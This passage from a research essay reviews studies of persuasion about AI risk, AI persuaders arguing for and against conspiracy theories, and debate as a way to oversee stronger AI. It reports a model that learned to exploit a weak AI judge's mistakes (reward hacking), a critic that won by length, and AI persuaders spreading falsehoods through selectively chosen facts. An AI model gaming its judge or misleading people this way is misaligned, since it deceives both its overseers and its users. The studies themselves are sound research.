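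Alexander's audience was unusual. Only about 2 percent had never heard of the debate over AI risk, and one commenter wondered whether the result would hold if someone "less beloved" ran the experiment. Readers could often tell which essays were meant to persuade them, so some may have raised their answers out of politeness. Alexander had tried to prevent this by giving only half of them a questionnaire beforehand, so that the rest had no earlier answer to raise. The two halves gave similar results, but readers without an earlier answer could also have answered higher out of politeness.

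Of the 3,627 people who answered the first survey, only 2,347 answered the second. If everyone who dropped out had gone back to their original view, the average gain after a month would be about 0.2 points instead of 0.3.

### Eleven short arguments, one of them about music

A long essay combines many arguments, so its effect doesn't show which of them worked. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* describes an informal poll of about 570 Americans that tested arguments of a few sentences each. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI, if developed, would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. They then read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their estimate again.

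In the first round, each argument came with counterarguments but no replies to them. For example, AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* lists the argument that AI will dominate people as people dominate other animals, because it will have superior abilities. One counterargument it lists is that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but haven't clearly dominated them. After reading the arguments and counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimate, seven raised it and 12 didn't change it. If people were equally likely to move either way, a split at least that uneven would happen about once in 80 tries.

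In the main round, which had 500 participants and no counterarguments, estimates rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points. Twenty percent raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and 65 percent didn't change it. The upward tendency could be luck, since a gap that large would appear about 7 percent of the time if people who changed their estimate were equally likely to raise or lower it. The pollsters compared different rounds instead of randomly assigning counterarguments within one round, so the groups that did and didn't see them may have differed in other ways.

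A commenter on the post called it embarrassing that counterarguments reversed the effect, and suggested adding a reply to each one. Research on two-sided messages has tested such replies on other subjects. But it is reasonable to lower an estimate after reading a good objection. Participants' initial estimates averaged 24 percent, with a median of 11 percent, and some participants may have had no particular reason for starting that high.

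One of the eleven arguments was a control. The pollsters introduced it like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it claimed only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling. At face value, this suggests that the public can't tell a reason for alarm from an irrelevant remark.

People may have honestly found the music argument compelling because, as a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* pointed out, it is a good argument about music. The average ratings of all eleven arguments also fell between 2 and 3, so ranking third is less impressive. The music argument was third worst at raising people's estimates of the risk, and the others near the bottom on that measure were mostly ones the pollsters considered weak. People's estimates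 may therefore have tracked the quality of the arguments better than their ratings did.

The poll is too small to settle this. If the 500 participants were divided evenly, about 45 saw each argument, and of those, about nine raised their estimate and about seven lowered it. The net share who raised their estimate (the share who raised it minus the share who lowered it) would have to differ by about 25 percentage points between two arguments for the pollsters to be confident that one did better. The answers were also erratic. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26 percent to zero. People changed their answers more often with a slider than with buttons, probably because it is hard to select the same number twice on a slider.

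The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates, although campaigners use it constantly. It may still have persuaded participants. Its text said that the median members of several expert groups often give extinction or similar disempowerment a 0.4 to 5 percent chance. Most participants had started above that, so those who deferred to the experts should have lowered their estimates.

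### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned him for about 35 minutes, partly using objections collected from colleagues. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares 89 people's estimates, before and after the event, of the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent.

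| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One further person had heard nothing about the arguments before.)

The people who knew least changed their estimates most. This could be reasonable learning, since a newcomer has more to learn from a talk than someone who already knows the arguments. It could also be that the case was weak and only people who knew the objections could resist it. The experts' answers don't help much in telling these explanations apart, because there were only ten experts and two of them changed their estimate. Even if experts were as likely to raise their estimates as the people who knew "a great deal", there would be an 8 percent chance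 that none of the ten would do so.

Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the talk, so people whom the talk surprised might have understated how much they knew beforehand, which would exaggerate the difference between the groups. The audience was also not skeptical to begin with, since 93 percent agreed before the talk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The results include only half of the about 180 people who attended. There was no control group, and Soares was both the speaker and one of the two people reporting the results. The answers were anonymous, which reduces the pressure to agree with him but doesn't remove it.

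Confidence rose by 0.3 points on a five-point scale, and by 0.8 among people who had known only a little. Kestin and Soares interpret this as evidence that people had really updated their beliefs. That may be right, but feeling surer after an hour is weak evidence of understanding. Laypeople also trusted their own judgement more after reading science articles that were merely easier to read.

### Before and after

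Several other studies compare people's views before and after they read or watch something. The Existential Risk Observatory, an advocacy group that tries to raise public awareness of existential risks, showed 500 American and Dutch participants one of ten news articles and videos, with 50 people assigned to each. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent.

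The group repeated this with 350 Americans and seven items in April 2023. Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-Risk in the News* reports that Yudkowsky's article in *Time* raised the average estimate by 11 points, while another *Time* article and one from Fox News each raised it by about 4. Longer articles and items from trusted outlets tended to do better. Readers may have used trust and length as cues, but the longer articles may also have given better reasons. The articles differed in too many ways to show which feature mattered, and with 50 people for each, a 7-point gap could easily be due to chance.

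Without a control group, researchers can't tell how much of a rise comes from the article. People may give a different answer because they have just spent ten minutes thinking about extinction, or because they have guessed what the researchers hope to find. The problem is worse when researchers don't ask for an estimate beforehand. For *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson had 100 people read one of four short texts and then say whether it had changed their concern about catastrophic risks from AI. Seventy-nine percent said they were more concerned. In the AI Impacts poll, which compared people's answers before and after reading, only 20 percent gave a higher answer the second time. The texts and participants differed between the two studies, and 20 of Wilson's participants were friends and family, but asking people whether a text has just affected them also invites them to say yes.

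Repeating a question can also distort a study's results, as can changing it. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had 97 Americans read excerpts about catastrophic risks. Afterwards they were less positive about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing could make AI safe. Their views on whether people might lose control of AI did not clearly change. But the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after, in the same order for everyone, so the second set may have drawn gloomier answers regardless of the excerpts. The result about society doesn't have this problem. Another 718 people read neutral descriptions of AI, and it made little difference whether the wording attributed human qualities to the software.

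The older results may also be out of date. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* describes surveys in which the share of Americans who named AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction rose from 7 percent in December 2022 to 34 percent in 2026. If arguments mostly persuade people who haven't heard them before, the same articles would probably have less effect today.

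### Ten thousand people and five headlines

Much larger randomised experiments avoid some of these problems. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments, with hypotheses registered in advance and 10,800 American and British participants in total. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none.

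Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. That is about 6 or 7 percent of the scale's range, similar to the effect of Alexander's essays, though the questions were different. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the rise was only 0.31 points and could have been due to chance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran.

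For the capability question, participants judged how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the harm, which mixes two beliefs. A reader could reasonably learn from a headline that AI might be able to do something terrible without thinking that it will. The control group read nothing, so any worrying news about AI might have produced some of the rise.

The experiments provide clearer evidence on the complaint in *Nature*'s editorial that talk of extinction distracts people from real problems. Participants who read about extinction showed no consistent drop in concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. Whichever headlines they had read, participants thought these immediate harms were more likely than a catastrophe.

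### Which arguments move people?

No ranking of arguments has held up across these studies. Alexander's essays all did about equally well. In the AI Impacts poll, arguments about people misusing AI, or about events moving too fast for people to control, raised estimates more than arguments about AI as a rival species. In Wilson's pilot of four texts, a story in which people gradually lose control did best and an explanation of why AI might pursue harmful goals did worst, but the differences could have been due to chance. A text about worried experts came second in that pilot, although the expert argument had come last in the AI Impacts poll.

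The most effective arguments may not be the soundest. One of the top three in the poll was that AI might give some people the power to impose a future that everyone else would find catastrophic. AI Impacts lists an obvious objection, that the same argument applies to anything that gives people more power. This is Aaronson's warning sign about proving too much. Participants in the main round never saw the objection.

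Campaigners have instead studied what makes people act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, who saw four at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. Focus groups that the consultancy Engagious ran in 2026 also favoured starting with present problems, according to its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

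Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should talk about everyday harms. But their method only compares messages with one another, so it doesn't show whether the lowest-ranked message still changes minds, or whether a top-ranked message about jobs changes anyone's view of extinction. People can also accept the danger and do nothing about it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 American voters in which 27 percent thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two top issues.

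### Measuring movement and accuracy together

All these studies measure how much people's beliefs changed, which doesn't show whether the beliefs became more accurate. Suppose the true chance of catastrophe is 5 percent, the median answer AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. Then the Harvard audience was far too worried before the talk and even further from the truth after it. If the true chance is 90 percent, the talk brought the audience closer to the truth, but the survey results would be the same.

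An experiment could measure both how much readers' beliefs change and how accurate those beliefs are if it used warnings whose outcomes are known or soon will be. Researchers might collect 40 technical warnings, half of which came true, leave out any that participants are likely to recognise, and ask equally skilled writers for the best honest case for and against each one. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) used a similar design, randomly assigning people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory to talk to an AI that argued either for it or against it. Random assignment matters because people who choose their own reading tend to choose what they already believe.

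Another group should read something unrelated of the same length, especially when the participants are skeptics. If researchers select people because they gave a very low estimate, some of them will have done so by accident or in a passing mood, and will give a higher one next time whatever they read (regression to the mean). *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conspiracy beliefs, controlled for this by having some participants chat with an AI about a topic such as cats versus dogs.

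The choice of control group can change the result. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people work with an AI to write a story about how a risk would affect their own lives. One control group read an expert's story on the same subject, and another used the same software to write about something unrelated. For cuts to science funding, personal stories raised support for funding by 0.16 standard deviations compared with the expert's story, but by only 0.10 compared with the unrelated writing, a difference that could be due to chance. For an attack on satellites, the effects were 0.54 compared with the expert's story and 0.67 compared with the unrelated writing. The stories made both risks feel much closer, but a risk can feel close without being likely. The software can be set up for any scenario, and one of the researchers' examples is a world in which gravity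 stops working.

To score accuracy, researchers can use the squared error, (p − x)², where p is the reader's probability and x is 1 if the warning came true and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose readers start at 50 percent on every warning and then read the case for it, written either as a vivid story or as a plain summary of the evidence. With invented results, the scores might be:

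| | Estimate for true warnings | Estimate for false warnings | Average rise | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading | 50% | 50% | – | 0.25 |
| After vivid stories | 60% | 60% | 10 points | 0.26 |
| After plain summaries | 75% | 45% | 10 points | 0.13 |

Both styles raise estimates by 10 points, so they would have counted as equally persuasive in every study described above. But the stories make readers' estimates slightly less accurate, while the summaries roughly halve the error.

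Skill at judging old warnings may not carry over to AI, where the outcome is unknown. Researchers could still test whether readers respond to the quality of an argument about AI by taking a case such as Carlsmith's and preparing a second version in which the evidence for one premise doesn't support it. Specialists from both sides would agree in advance that the step fails. Readers who notice quality should change their minds less after reading the flawed version. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting a 3-point difference between the versions would take about 700 readers per version. Detecting a difference as small as the 1.3-point rise in the AI Impacts poll would take about 3,700 per version.

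The experiment should also record who declines to read. In every study here, people had already agreed to take part, whereas a skeptic who is handed a hundred-page report first decides whether to open it. Researchers could show participants only the title, author names, length and summary, and ask whether they want to read the rest. They could then pay a random half of those who declined to read the argument anyway, to find out how many sound arguments people had turned away and whether reading them would have made any difference.

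## Whether true claims persuade better than false ones

If true claims persuade better than false ones, a reader can treat being persuaded as evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on a ratio:

chance of being persuaded if the claim is true ÷ chance of being persuaded if it is false

Finding an argument persuasive is evidence for its conclusion only if arguments for true claims persuade more often than arguments for false ones. When Scott Alexander read rival theories of ancient history, he found each convincing in turn, so his conviction was no evidence of which was right. Researchers can estimate how often true and false claims persuade by testing questions whose answers they know. Many now use AI systems as the persuaders, because an AI can argue either side of a question thousands of times.

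### Right and wrong answers in a quiz

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave 888 people a ten-question quiz with two answer choices per question and paid them for correct answers. Some worked alone. The others chatted about each question with a partner, who was either a person paid to persuade them or the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the partner to argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers knew only that the advice might not be helpful. A second experiment used another model, DeepSeek v3.

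| Persuader | Correct when working alone | Correct when persuader argues for the right answer | Correct when persuader argues for the wrong answer | Average of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% | 70.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% | 68.8% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% | 70.7% |

Claude raised people's accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for the truth and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued for a falsehood. Human persuaders raised and lowered accuracy by equal amounts, so listening to a person who was as likely to mislead as to help did not improve accuracy on average.

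But these figures hide an advantage for the truth, because most people already knew the right answer, which left few for a truthful persuader to win over. Assuming that nobody moved away from the answer Claude was pushing, Claude won over about 41 percent of those who would otherwise have been wrong but only about 22 percent of those who would otherwise have been right, a ratio of about 1.9.

Being persuaded of an answer is real but weak evidence that it is right. Before the chat, the answer a quiz taker had rejected had about a 30 percent chance of being right. If Claude then talked the person into it, the chance rose to 45 percent, so the person's first answer was still slightly more likely to be correct. With human persuaders the chance rose to 50 percent, and with DeepSeek only from 25 to 32 percent. Even these increases may not come from the quality of the arguments, since people with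 a wrong answer are often guessing, which makes them easy to persuade.

As the quiz went on, quiz takers followed Claude's wrong advice less often, but followed its right advice almost as often as before. When someone stayed at least 80 percent sure of a correct answer that Claude had argued against, they followed its advice on 61 percent of later questions, compared with 73 percent otherwise. Apparently they had caught it misleading them on a subject they knew, and trusted it less on the rest. Liu and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and people showed no such caution towards human partners. Still, a reader can test a long report in the same way by first reading the pages on a subject they know well.

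### More claims, less accuracy

To test which persuasion strategies work, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss one of 707 political positions with one of 19 AI models. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to recast the issue in terms of the listener's moral values were less persuasive than models given no particular strategy.

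Information density, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation, mattered most for persuasion. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But the changes that made a model more persuasive usually made it less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to supply information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The researchers estimated that an AI combining all the most persuasive features would get 30 percent of its claims wrong, compared with 16 percent for the average version they tested.

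The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. Telling a model to make up information did not make it more persuasive, and the number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. More likely, a model pressed for more facts runs out of accurate ones. The study measured whether the claims were accurate, not whether the conclusions were true, because the conclusions were political positions with no agreed right answer.

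AI can supply claims much faster than people can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had spent about eight hours researching the issues. The AI still moved opinions by 4.6 points more. The debaters took about a minute and a half to write each reply, which averaged 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had received coaching.

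The listeners could barely detect inaccuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were also as closely linked as true ones to the feeling of having learned a lot. The AI's persuasive effect faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later.

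Nobody knows why the number of claims matters so much. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one reason a particular listener cares about. Listeners may also take the number itself as a sign that the case is strong, as students with little personal stake in the issue did when they read nine arguments instead of three. On any of these accounts, someone persuaded by 37 claims in 15 minutes should be slow to conclude that the claims were true.

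### Arguing for and against conspiracies

Research on conspiracy theories at first seems more hopeful. In *Just the Facts*, people who believed a conspiracy theory talked to an AI that argued against it. The experimenters changed one feature of the conversation at a time and measured how far belief fell on a 0-to-100 scale.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
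| Ordinary version | 10.9 |
| AI keeps its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants expect a debate | 11.9 |
| AI tries to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Participants know the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI argues without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version was clearly weaker than the ordinary one. The short replies used about half as many words but kept two-thirds of the factual claims. In a second experiment, a single message tailored to the person's belief had about 79 percent of the effect of a full conversation. For the versions in the table, the experimenters could reliably detect only losses of more than half the ordinary effect, so announcing a motive may still make the argument somewhat less persuasive.

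The conspiracy theorists in the experiment responded to evidence, even though many psychologists had thought such people were immune to it. But the AI always argued against the conspiracy theory, so it was usually on the true side. The experiment therefore can't show whether people responded to good evidence or to anything that looked like evidence.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran the missing comparison. This is the study mentioned earlier in which an AI argued for or against theories that people were unsure about. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against, a difference that could easily be chance. Yet 91 percent of the theories were false. People also rated the arguments for the conspiracies as slightly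 stronger. (The paper reports that the AI's overall ratings favoured the other side when the researchers pooled all four of their experiments, so such ratings are a poor guide either way.)

The truth did have an advantage in the largest changes of mind. Sixteen percent of people changed their belief by 40 points or more when the AI argued against a conspiracy theory, compared with 7 percent when it argued for one. Arguments for a theory made many people think it might be true, while arguments against it made a smaller number give it up almost entirely.

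People's public statements also tracked the truth better than their beliefs did. In a later experiment with four newer models, conversations against a theory cut the share of people who would post in support of it by 24 percentage points. When Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4 argued for the theory, they raised that share by only about 9 points, which could be due to chance. This may be because people apply a higher standard before they share a claim, or because they expect to look foolish. In the second case, they would be just as cautious about a true claim that sounds absurd.

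Telling the persuader to be honest made much more difference than anything the audience did. When Costello and colleagues told the ordinary version of GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its effect in favour of conspiracies fell from 11.9 points to 4.6, while its effect against them stayed at about 11. In 15 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a conspiracy theory, it didn't, and it often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts. An honest persuader therefore has more trouble arguing for a false claim, so its success is some evidence that the claim is true.

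Even when each fact was true, the AI could mislead people by choosing facts that suggested a false conclusion and leaving out their context. In the experiments without the honesty instruction, even the most accurate quarter of the conversations arguing for conspiracy theories raised belief by about 11 points. A reader who checked every sentence in one of them might have found little wrong. After a second conversation, in which an AI corrected the false claims made in the first, people believed the theory less than they had at the start.

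### Two advocates and a judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two AIs argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than either decides which is right. Irving and colleagues hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one convincingly, so the truthful side would usually win.

Early results on debate were mixed, as Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) recount in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Parrish and colleagues (2022) had people argue for one or two turns about a long text, and the judges became no more accurate. Michael and colleagues (2023) hid the text from the judge and found that debate helped when the debaters were skilled people, but not when they were GPT-4. Khan and colleagues (2024) got good results with AI debaters. Their judges did even better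 when the debaters were more persuasive, presumably because both sides had improved.

Part of the benefit may have come from hiding the text from the judge, because a debater could then quote decisive lines that the judge had not seen. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the whole passage. Similarly, if the aide with the hundred-page report lacks only time, a critic can help by pointing to the page that matters, but this will not help much if the aide cannot understand that page.

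*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest experiment with human judges, which used no hidden text. The researchers asked people about scientific and technological developments that few of them knew well, such as "mirror life", and chose judges so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite answers, with three turns each of up to 100 words. The share of judges who were right rose from 41 to 58 percent. In another group, where a single AI argued for one answer and the judge could question it, accuracy went from 51 to 49 percent.

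The rise from 41 to 58 percent is weak evidence on its own. Judges guessing at random would have reached 50 percent, and the figures imply only about 92 judges, too few to distinguish 58 percent from chance. But judges in another group, who read a debate before discussing it with one another, went from 52 to 63 percent. Across the two groups, about 61 percent of judges were right after the debate, which is better than chance but far from reliable. Discussion afterwards did not improve accuracy, though a simple vote among judges was slightly more accurate than the average judge.

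Judges' confidence also separated better answers from worse ones. Only about a quarter of the judges were at least 85 percent confident after a debate. They were right 75 percent of the time, so they were overconfident.

With AI judges, the results depend on the models. Carro and colleagues found that debate made GPT-5.2 more accurate but did not clearly help most of the other models. Elasky and colleagues paired stronger models with weaker judges on programming problems and logic puzzles, where a computer can check the answer. Adding a critic helped in three of the five pairs, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat the criticism without checking it. Five pairs are too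 few to show that these differences determine whether a critic helps, but it is plausible that they do. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so a reader with little time might get most of the benefit from one good critique.

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model to solve mathematics problems, rewarding it whenever a weaker AI judge accepted its answer. When the judge saw only the solution, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, winning more approval while fewer of its answers were right. Adding a critic, rewarded for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong, kept the judge reliable for much longer. This is direct evidence that practice at persuading a judge without opposition can break the link between persuasion and truth.

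The critic could also exploit the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues had to limit it to 150 words. The limit stopped the critic from winning through length, much as a limit on length and speed had removed the AI's advantage over the champion debaters. But it also prevented the critic from explaining complicated errors properly, which is a serious drawback when the argument is itself complicated.

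### When neither side can find the flaw

Debate depends on someone being able to find the mistake in a bad argument. Suppose a debater presents a 100-step argument for a false conclusion. One step is wrong, but neither debater knows which. The opponent may have good independent reasons to think the conclusion is false, and so be sure there is a mistake, but each step looks acceptable on its own. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

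If the opponent challenges a random step of the flawed argument, the judge will find nothing wrong with that step 99 times out of 100. A sound argument would survive the same challenge every time. So a judge who began 50 percent confident that the argument was sound should be only 50.3 percent confident after it survives, even though both sides did their best. This can happen even if the author is honest, because an author who has made a subtle mistake doesn't know where it is either.

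No general rule about unrefuted arguments separates the sound ones from the unsound. If an argument stands until someone finds its flaw, a debater can defend almost anything by making the case long and intricate enough. But no long argument can win, however sound, if opponents can defeat it by insisting that it must contain an undiscovered flaw. People disputing AI risk sometimes rely on one of these rules. Believers point out that nobody has refuted the case, and skeptics answer that long arguments about the future are usually wrong.

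Elasky and colleagues mention a proposed remedy called prover-estimator debate. One debater breaks the claim into smaller ones, and the other estimates how likely each is. The second debater can then spread doubt over many steps without naming the faulty one. The proposal is so far mainly theoretical, and the experiments with human judges don't test the problem it addresses. That problem arises with arguments too long for anyone to check completely, and the debates in Carro's experiment ran to at most 600 words.

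Mistakes in a risk argument are easier to locate in its main premises than in the reasoning that supports them. Carlsmith's case for AI risk has only six main premises, so a critic can say exactly which one seems wrong and by how much. But two specialists may agree that the crux is a figure such as the 40 percent for the difficulty of building safe systems, and still be unable to say which sentence in the many pages of reasoning behind it is mistaken.

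### How much a change of mind is worth

In the quiz, Claude was about twice as likely to persuade someone when it argued for the truth. Very large changes of belief about conspiracies were also about twice as common when the AI argued against the theory. Nobody has measured the ratio for long risk arguments, but two is a reasonable figure to try. At that ratio, a skeptic who gave a claim a 10 percent chance and then found the argument for it convincing should move to about 18 percent, however certain the argument made them feel. With the success rates from the quiz, a skeptic who read the argument and was not convinced should move down to about 8 percent, so failing to be persuaded is also weak evidence.

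The ratio should be higher if the persuader sticks to accurate claims and presents them in context, because a false conclusion is then harder to support. It should also be higher if the reader knows enough to catch some of the errors, or if a capable opponent has had the same opportunity to reply. If the 75 percent accuracy of the most confident debate judges applied to risk arguments, the ratio would be three, and the skeptic's 10 percent would become 25 percent.

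Persuasiveness will be weak evidence that a claim is true when an unopposed author can supply any number of supporting claims that the reader can't check. With AI, an author can now do this for either side of a question. A reader who feels persuaded should therefore ask whether the same author could have written something equally convincing if the claim were false. If so, the argument's persuasiveness doesn't count for much until a critic able to find its mistakes has examined it.

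## Which ways of presenting a risk argument are legitimate

An author with a sound warning has to persuade readers who will spend only ten minutes on it. Most of what persuades such readers, such as a clear summary, a frightening story or famous signatures, works just as well for a false warning. Authors who want readers to believe them only if they are right need a way to decide which of these methods to use.

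### A test with two conditions

A reasonable test of whether a practice for presenting risk arguments is legitimate has two conditions. The practice should help a sound argument more, or hurt it less, than an unsound one (the soundness condition). The author should also be able to tell readers about the practice, and why they use it, without giving them good reason to trust the argument less (the disclosure condition).

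The soundness condition follows from what readers want, which is to accept good arguments and reject bad ones. Suppose readers receive equal numbers of sound and unsound arguments. With invented figures, three ways of presenting them might have these results:

| Presentation | Sound arguments accepted | Unsound arguments accepted | Share of accepted arguments that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 40% | 20% | 67% |
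| Plain text with a vivid story | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Plain text with the weakest step marked | 35% | 10% | 78% |

The story raises acceptance of sound and unsound arguments alike by 20 points, so a larger share of the arguments readers accept are unsound. Marking the weakest step lowers acceptance of both, but unsound arguments lose half of their readers and sound ones lose only an eighth. Marking the weakest step therefore meets the soundness condition, even though it makes the author less persuasive.

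The disclosure condition rules out deceptions even when they happen to favour the truth. Suppose an author secretly pays a specialist to review a report and presents the review as independent. If the specialist is conscientious, the review will help sound reports more than unsound ones, but readers who learned about the payment would rightly discount the review. Disclosure isn't enough by itself, though. An AI that argued against conspiracy theories changed people's minds nearly as much when they knew it would try to as when they didn't. An author could likewise tell readers that they intend to frighten them and still frighten them into believing something false.

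The test is hard to apply because authors usually believe their own arguments are sound, so almost any practice that helps their case will seem to help the truth. They can correct for this by asking whether they would accept the same practice from an opponent they think is wrong. Researchers have rarely measured how a practice affects sound and unsound arguments separately, so applying the test often takes judgement. The result can also change over time, as it has for tidy references now that AI can produce them in minutes.

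### Schneider's double bind

The best-known remark on this subject comes from a 1989 *Discover* magazine interview with the climate scientist Stephen Schneider. He said that scientists must tell the whole truth, including "all the doubts, the caveats, the ifs, ands, and buts". But he said they also want to reduce the risk of disastrous climate change, and for that they need public support, which takes a lot of media coverage. So they have to "offer up scary scenarios, make simplified, dramatic statements" and say little about their doubts. He called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula could solve. He said each scientist had to find the right balance between being effective and being honest, and added, "I hope that means being both."

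Critics usually quote the middle of this statement and leave out the end. In 1996 the economist Julian Simon, who thought environmental fears were exaggerated, quoted Schneider in the newsletter of the American Physical Society as saying "Scientists should consider stretching the truth". Schneider had never said this, and Simon told the editor about the mistake only after the issue had gone to print. Schneider replied in the same newsletter that he had been complaining about interviews too short for either the caveats or the dangers, and that he had campaigned against the idea that the ends justify the means.

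The full statement is much better than the quoted half, but it still lets each scientist choose a balance that the audience can't see. Keeping quiet about doubts fails both conditions of the test. It helps unsound arguments more than sound ones, because there are usually more doubts to leave out, and no author could comfortably write, "I have left out my doubts so that you will act."

Schneider's own remedies are legitimate. He recommended using metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, perhaps a loaded die, and writing at several lengths, from editorials to books, so that anyone who wants the caveats can find them. Scientists who give probabilities should say which ones are subjective and what they are based on. They should also tell audiences that what can happen and how likely it is are scientific questions, but that deciding what to do about it depends on values.

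The philosopher Hugh Desmond described a similar dilemma during the COVID-19 pandemic. Experts who play down uncertainty may get people to change their behaviour quickly, but they have to face the same public if they turn out to be wrong.

### Informing and persuading

In *The ethics of scientific communication under uncertainty* (2014), Robert Keohane, Melissa Lane and the climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer tried to replace personal balancing with five principles: honesty, precision, relevance to the audience, openness about the process, and a statement of how uncertain the conclusions are. Some of these matter in themselves, but scientists may trade the others off against each other because they are only means to an end.

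The main case is the IPCC's 2007 report. Scientists couldn't say how quickly the ice sheets of Greenland and West Antarctica might disintegrate, so the published figures for sea-level rise were incomplete, and some readers may have underestimated the danger. Leaving out a quantity that nobody can calculate is legitimate if the authors mention the gap right beside the figure, because a caveat several pages away doesn't help an official who copies the figure into a memo.

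In 2020, Michael Blastland, a writer and broadcaster, and colleagues proposed a stricter approach with five rules: inform rather than persuade, offer balance but not false balance, disclose uncertainties, state the quality of the evidence, and correct likely misunderstandings in advance. In *Unvarnished truths bridge divides. But where can you get them?* (2021), Blastland defends the first rule by arguing that people who feel pushed often push back, and that many only want straight information so they can decide for themselves. We would not want a surgeon to talk a patient into an operation the patient had made an informed decision to refuse.

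Blastland concedes that the line between informing and persuading is blurred, and that in a burning theatre it is right to shout "get out or die!" This is a hard case for the two-condition test, because the shout works equally well when there is no fire. Shouting is still justified, since nobody has time to weigh evidence and leaving is little trouble. Neither reason applies to a warning about 2060 that calls for expensive precautions.

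The last four of Blastland's rules pass the test easily. The first, to inform and not persuade, is too strict for someone who has studied a danger and believes governments should act. Such a person can say so openly and still give readers everything they need to disagree, so legitimacy depends on how an author persuades. A text that only informs can also mislead, as the AI did when it promoted conspiracy theories by choosing accurate facts and leaving out their context.

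### The case against openness

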